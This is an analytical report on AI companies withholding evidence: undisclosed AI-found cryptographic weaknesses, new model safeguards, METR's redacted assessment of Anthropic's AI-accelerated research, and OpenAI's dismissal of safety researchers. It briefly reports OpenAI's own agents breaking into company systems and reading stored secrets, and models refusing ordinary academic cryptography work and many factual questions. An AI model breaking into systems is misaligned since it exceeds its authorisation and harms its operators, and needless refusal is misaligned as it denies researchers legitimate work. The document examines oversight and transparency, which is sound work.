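Recorded data strengthens the case for delay, because replacing an algorithm protects new messages but not those a spy has already copied. If the weaknesses affect the secrecy of messages, publishing a practical attack would expose years of stored traffic at once.

Theft is also a real risk. A stolen model needs a lot of expensive hardware to run, whereas a mathematical method may fit into a few pages. OpenAI's own agents had broken into its systems in July and could read hundreds of stored secrets, so officials had reason to worry about how well the companies could protect such a method. Keeping it secret would also achieve little if customers could ask a similar model to find it again, which is the best argument for the new safeguards on commercial models.

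How much the delay helps depends on how soon others find the same weaknesses. Suppose a rival needs 90 days, which is how far some estimates place Chinese models behind American ones. An organisation that can replace its cryptography in seven months, roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI are attempting, would be exposed for four months instead of seven. One that needs four years would be exposed for 45 months instead of 48. Secrecy lasting only 90 days would therefore help fast organisations proportionally much more than slow ones. The delay could be much longer if the discovery took an unusual model or a lot of computing power, or shorter if a foreign agency already knows about the weaknesses.

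The warning may have shortened the time before rivals found the weaknesses. Once the companies had announced that AI could find them, and the NSA had listed the methods it wanted removed, rivals knew roughly where to look. Without the warning, though, defenders would have kept to their old schedule. The early response suggests that it worked, since Google and the software community Mozilla both sped up their plans afterwards.

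### Objections to stopping the research

Withholding a finding is a different decision from stopping the search for more. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing legitimate research, arguing that adversaries would still make similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI quoted this argument with approval in their joint statement, by which time both had reportedly stopped such research.

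Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects foreign companies to do whatever work Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of the news agency's sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. That is almost two-thirds of its lead over China, if the 90-day estimate is right. The comparison is rough, since a lead in general ability may not be a lead in breaking codes, and nobody outside China knows how hard its companies are trying. But two American companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third with similar models could too. The two companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

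The companies defend their search for these weaknesses by saying that early discovery gives defenders time. Lovelace, a critic of the industry, asks why they were trying to break these systems at all, and complains that governments, businesses and ordinary people now have to deal with the result. The companies did everyone a service by finding the weaknesses first and giving warning if others would soon have found them. But if the weaknesses would otherwise have stayed hidden until after the move to post-quantum cryptography, the companies created much of the danger. The longer others would take to find the weaknesses, the stronger the case for keeping them secret and the weaker the case for having done the research.

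Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried to break it and failed, a point the joint statement also makes. Castro (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that public testing has also protected people from their own government. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let officials read messages. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST later withdrew.

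These examples are most relevant to the NSA's reported wish to see findings first. The agency protects American systems, but it also breaks codes, so it can benefit from knowing about a weakness that others don't. Foreigners who rely on the same cryptography have even less reason than Americans to be comfortable with this. Reuters' sources also said that the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and forbid them to read it.

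#### Limits on what models will do

The cryptographer Paul Grubbs is most worried about the limits on models. By 8 December, Anthropic had barred customers from using Claude to develop better ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The new safeguards cover attacks on current standards and on their post-quantum replacements, so they might well stop an outsider from repeating the work on HAWK. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards may also block the design of new cryptography and some research in number theory and computational complexity. Finding bugs in cryptographic software is still allowed.

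Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models. That figure is a poor measure of the harm to research, because very few of Claude's users are cryptographers and a tiny share of all sessions could be a large share of theirs. Grubbs had already heard from colleagues that models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier.

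He fears that the limits will slow the repair of the internet, because engineers need to understand an attack and test new designs against it. He thinks large companies will probably negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers will not. Over time, he expects cryptographers to leave American universities for Europe or for the AI companies, where their work would become secret. He also warns that the NSA could gain the control over academic cryptography that it has sought at various times for half a century. His own work would suffer under the rules, which were only days old when he made this forecast.

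His objection is strongest against the lack of exceptions. The safeguards apply even to customers whom Anthropic has already vetted for security work, whereas in April the company gave selected defenders access to its most dangerous model. Managed access for known cryptographers would let them test replacements without giving everyone a code-breaking tool. But Anthropic would still decide who counts as a cryptographer, and a vetted user could leak a discovery. On the same day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a stricter proposal that governments and national laboratories might keep certain AI abilities, including breaking encryption, to themselves.

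### Whether the companies acted well, and who could tell

Anthropic appears to have chosen which results to publish by how dangerous they were. It published an attack on a scheme that nobody used, another on a weakened cipher, and a third that nobody could carry out. It withheld the weaknesses in cryptography that people depend on. OpenAI also withheld its findings, in a year when both companies were competing to announce mathematical discoveries. This is good evidence of their intentions, and it matches the expectation that careful developers will not publish everything they can.

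The episode is a weaker test of what the companies do under race pressure. Neither company makes much money from breaking codes, and either would have faced enormous liability if criminals had used its method to rob banks. We also don't know what they would have done without government involvement. If the reports are right, three fierce competitors stopped the same line of research within about two months because an agency that could speak to all of them asked them to. That is encouraging for people who want governments to coordinate a wider slowdown, because Karnofsky had thought such rivals would not hold back together. But cryptography is a small part of the companies' work, and pausing it did not stop them from selling better models.

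The public also cannot check the companies' account of their own conduct. They say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but withhold the dates that would show whether they did. They also say there is no immediate threat, and the only organisation known to have confirmed this from the evidence is the US government, which consulted the companies in reaching its assessment. The NSA has the expertise to judge the findings, but its interest in codes that it can break is a reason not to rely on its judgment alone. NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, published a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. Soghoian reads the statement as assessing only the research that Anthropic had published.

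Some other people know more. Cloudflare received a briefing, and Soghoian understands that experts who know about the findings have had to promise secrecy. If they speak out, they risk losing access to the most important event of their careers. He thinks the secrecy has caused panic, which could lead organisations to rush a complicated upgrade and break important systems. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST, rather than the NSA, speaking for the government.

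A company can sometimes prove that it has broken a cipher without explaining how, by recovering a secret key that someone else chose. This works only if the company has enough computing power to run the attack. Otherwise, independent experts have to examine the method. Anthropic had already arranged such a review for its lattice papers, giving CIRG two weeks with the results, and CIRG published its own conclusions. CIRG, or a similar group with members from several countries, could study the unpublished weaknesses and report how serious they are without revealing the method. CIRG has also asked AI companies to disclose which systems their models failed to break and how much effort went into the attempts. This would help defenders choose replacements while giving attackers much less than a working method would.

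## Safety evidence kept inside companies

Frontier developers withhold evidence that outsiders need to decide whether a developer deserves their trust, such as how quickly its models are improving and how well staff can monitor those models. There is a good reason to withhold an attack on a widely used cipher, because publishing it could help thieves. But the evidence developers withhold about themselves would usually be more useful to a competitor than to a criminal, and some of it would merely embarrass the company.

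### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, begin studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees did the work between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal figures on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free to analyse the data. Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR called this access unprecedented, and Mowshowitz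 quotes the passage with approval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR was checking Anthropic's records and could not rerun the tests behind them.

METR used an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which put them on the same timeline as public models. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

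| Calculation | Present rate of progress, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes mainly from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks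 than other companies' are.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would be roughly 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but thought that other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of their ideas. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for hardware, and may still fail.

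### What readers of the redacted assessment can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published, and METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

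| Claim | What a reader can do | What a reader cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public models have improved quickly | Test them | – |
| Progress has roughly doubled once unreleased models are included | Take the scores from METR's chart and redraw the trend | Confirm that the scores are right |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | Follow METR's published reasoning | Weigh the redacted evidence against it |
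| No bottleneck is about to stop the acceleration | Note that METR found none | Examine the analysis, which Anthropic removed |

The result depends heavily on unreleased models, which no outsider can test. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looks only at the public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. That argument is much harder to make when the chart includes the internal models.

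The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Even an honest evaluator can misread evidence like this, and readers who haven't seen it cannot catch the mistake. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

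Even so, the redacted version was useful. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the full text. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The assessment also changed the minds of people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Since such well-informed people had underestimated the speed-up so much, legislators relying on public information had little chance of doing better.

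Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The subject probably explains much of the difference. Evidence about whether a model might sabotage its developer is of limited use to a rival, whereas a rival can use evidence about where AI speeds up research to decide where to invest. As AI improves itself faster, outsiders need that evidence more, but it also becomes more valuable to competitors.

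### What Anthropic's August report left out

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it also said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

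METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found that the public report had understated the acceleration, and thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic can say its public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But its safety policy requires more of it at a doubling, and most readers would have taken the sentence to mean that the company was some way short of that. Anthropic had written down its doubts and left them out of the public version. Admitting them seems unlikely to have helped a competitor build a better model. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR both versions, because that is the only reason anyone outside the company knows about the difference.

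In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the previous report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion. METR objected to the size and framing of the staff survey the report relied on, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate research completely. By November, METR thought this speed-up was happening.

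### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR's findings depend on employees willing to talk to it. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for it.

OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. Its public statement, quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

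The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts.

| Researcher | Conduct in dispute | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR, which he says is the reason OpenAI gave him, verbally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood |
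| Jasmine Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Mikita Balesni | Contact with other companies about keeping models easy to monitor | Senior staff knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

All three also denied leaking information for an article in *The Information* about whether OpenAI's newest models were becoming harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard that colleagues were blaming them over a memo shared with the board, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

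ABC News reports that Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI also says its policies were clear, but the researchers say the company was still writing its policies for the METR investigation while the investigation was going on. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because nobody has published the policies, the messages or the findings of OpenAI's inquiry. Employers often say little about why they dismiss people, sometimes for good legal reasons, and dismissed employees have an interest in presenting their conduct well.

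Whichever account is true, remaining staff who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't know what is safe to tell an evaluator, and the easiest solution is to say less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clear rules for working with outside safety organisations and to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Clear rules would be only a small burden on OpenAI if its account of the dismissals is correct.

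Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar complaint earlier. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had more and more say over what was appropriate. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

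Google DeepMind had long been among the most open large laboratories. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had made publishing considerably harder. Generative AI papers it considered strategic had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company now publishing Google's 2017 paper on Transformers, the design behind nearly all language models.

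Some of the staff complaints were about safety evidence. People told the newspaper that the company had stopped a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look hostile to OpenAI, and that the company was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look weaker or less safe than competitors' models. Others complained that the rules hurt their careers and said that some colleagues had left.

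Google DeepMind answered that it remained committed to advancing AI research and was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it published such work after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. The same person said the new process spared researchers from spending months on papers that would never be approved, and that Google DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year.

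A six-month delay is minor compared with OpenAI's refusal to describe how it trained GPT-4 or o1. Suppressing unflattering comparisons would be more serious, because a delayed paper eventually reaches everyone, while a company that publishes only the comparisons it wins misleads the public for as long as it does so. The newspaper's evidence of such suppression came from unnamed staff, and outsiders cannot tell how many papers were never published.

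### Whether sharing safety work pays

Companies have a selfish reason to share safety work. If one developer's model causes a disaster, governments and customers may turn against all of them, so each gains when its rivals become safer. As an example with invented figures, suppose that sharing a method lowers the chance of a serious accident at a rival by 2 percentage points, and that such an accident would cost the company that shares it $10 billion in lost business and stricter regulation. Sharing the method then gains the company $200 million on average, so it should share unless it would lose more than that in competitive advantage.

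American nuclear operators reached a similar conclusion after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what each operator learns from its mistakes. But most of those operators sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by helping one another. AI companies compete for the same customers, so one company's failure may send business to another. After OpenAI cancelled a release in September, some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

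Much safety work also improves the product, as RLHF and the reasoning method behind o1 did. A company loses more by sharing such work than by sharing safety work that doesn't improve its product.

| What a company could share | What a rival's product would gain | What the company would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of accidents and near misses | Little | Reputation, and perhaps lawsuits |
| Safety tests of public models | Little | Reputation, if the results are bad |
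| Monitors and filters against misuse | Something, because business customers want secure products | A modest advantage |
| Training methods that make models do what users want | A great deal | A large advantage |
| Evidence of how AI speeds up research | A great deal, if it shows where to invest | A large advantage |

The first two kinds are the easiest to share, and OpenAI and Anthropic tried the second in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and they published their results on the same day in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to go along with simulated requests for help with serious crimes, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most of its tests. OpenAI found that Claude followed its developer's instructions well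 when a user tried to override them, but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but made more mistakes.

Both companies published results that were favourable to their rival, which neither had much reason to do alone. But they exchanged no training methods, and both had released newer models by the time they published, so the tests were of limited help to anyone choosing a model that month. In early August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. The companies evidently thought they could test each other's models while competing fiercely.

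Balesni's work at OpenAI involved a harder kind of sharing. He wanted several companies to commit to models whose reasoning people can read. A company that breaks such a commitment might get a more capable model, so each company needs evidence that the others are complying. To provide it, staff have to discuss unreleased designs with competitors. Rules strict enough to prevent every leak would probably prevent these discussions too.

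### Ways to check without publishing

Anthropic prefers confidential outside review. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. It would instead show the evidence to evaluators, who would publish their reasoned conclusions. It has given a METR team access like an employee's and is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says that evaluators should hold no shares in the companies they examine.

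Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that ties like these would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.

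The November assessment weakens the charge about independence, because METR told the public that Anthropic had understated something important. But it supports the charge about authority, because Anthropic decided which requests to grant and what METR could publish, and it can withdraw METR's access. Two and a half people are also very few to examine a company this size. A second team could at least read the same hidden evidence and publish its own conclusion. That would be especially useful here because the evidence was open to several interpretations, and any disagreement between the teams would show the public how much depended on judgement.

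A trusted intermediary could go further by holding the evidence itself and deciding who may see it, as IBBIS does with the data from Microsoft's biosecurity study. Several qualified groups could then apply for access, and the company would not choose between them. The intermediary could also publish the material once it was no longer useful to rivals. But an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information either time, and has since spent more on security.

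Waiting also makes the evidence less useful when AI is moving this fast. If the pace of progress has doubled, evidence kept secret for a year comes out after two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Delayed publication would help people judge whether METR had been right, but it would come too late for most of the decisions the assessment was meant to inform.

Reviewers and intermediaries see only what companies agree to show them, unless the law requires more. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She wrote that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers, and she accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the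 same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but said a parliamentary committee could still see it, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's second request answers the objection that White raised. Anthropic would need another reason to refuse again, such as doubt that the committee could keep the material safe. But a British committee has little practical power over an American company. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should want to see the full assessment, and he supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

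A general duty to disclose would be more reliable than a summons after the event. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, lets large developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish, but requires them to explain the redactions as far as they can and to keep the originals for five years. This preserves the evidence but doesn't give anyone outside the company access to it. A stronger law could require companies to give a regulator a few figures in confidence, such as the benchmark scores of unreleased models and the dates when staff began using them. METR's main calculation relied on these figures. The regulator would need staff who could interpret the figures and security good enough to protect them.

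The Californian law also protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. It does not cover talking to a private evaluator, so it would do little for someone in Korbak's position. Legislators could extend it to employees who answer questions from an evaluator their company has invited in, while still letting the company punish anyone who passes its secrets to a competitor or the press.
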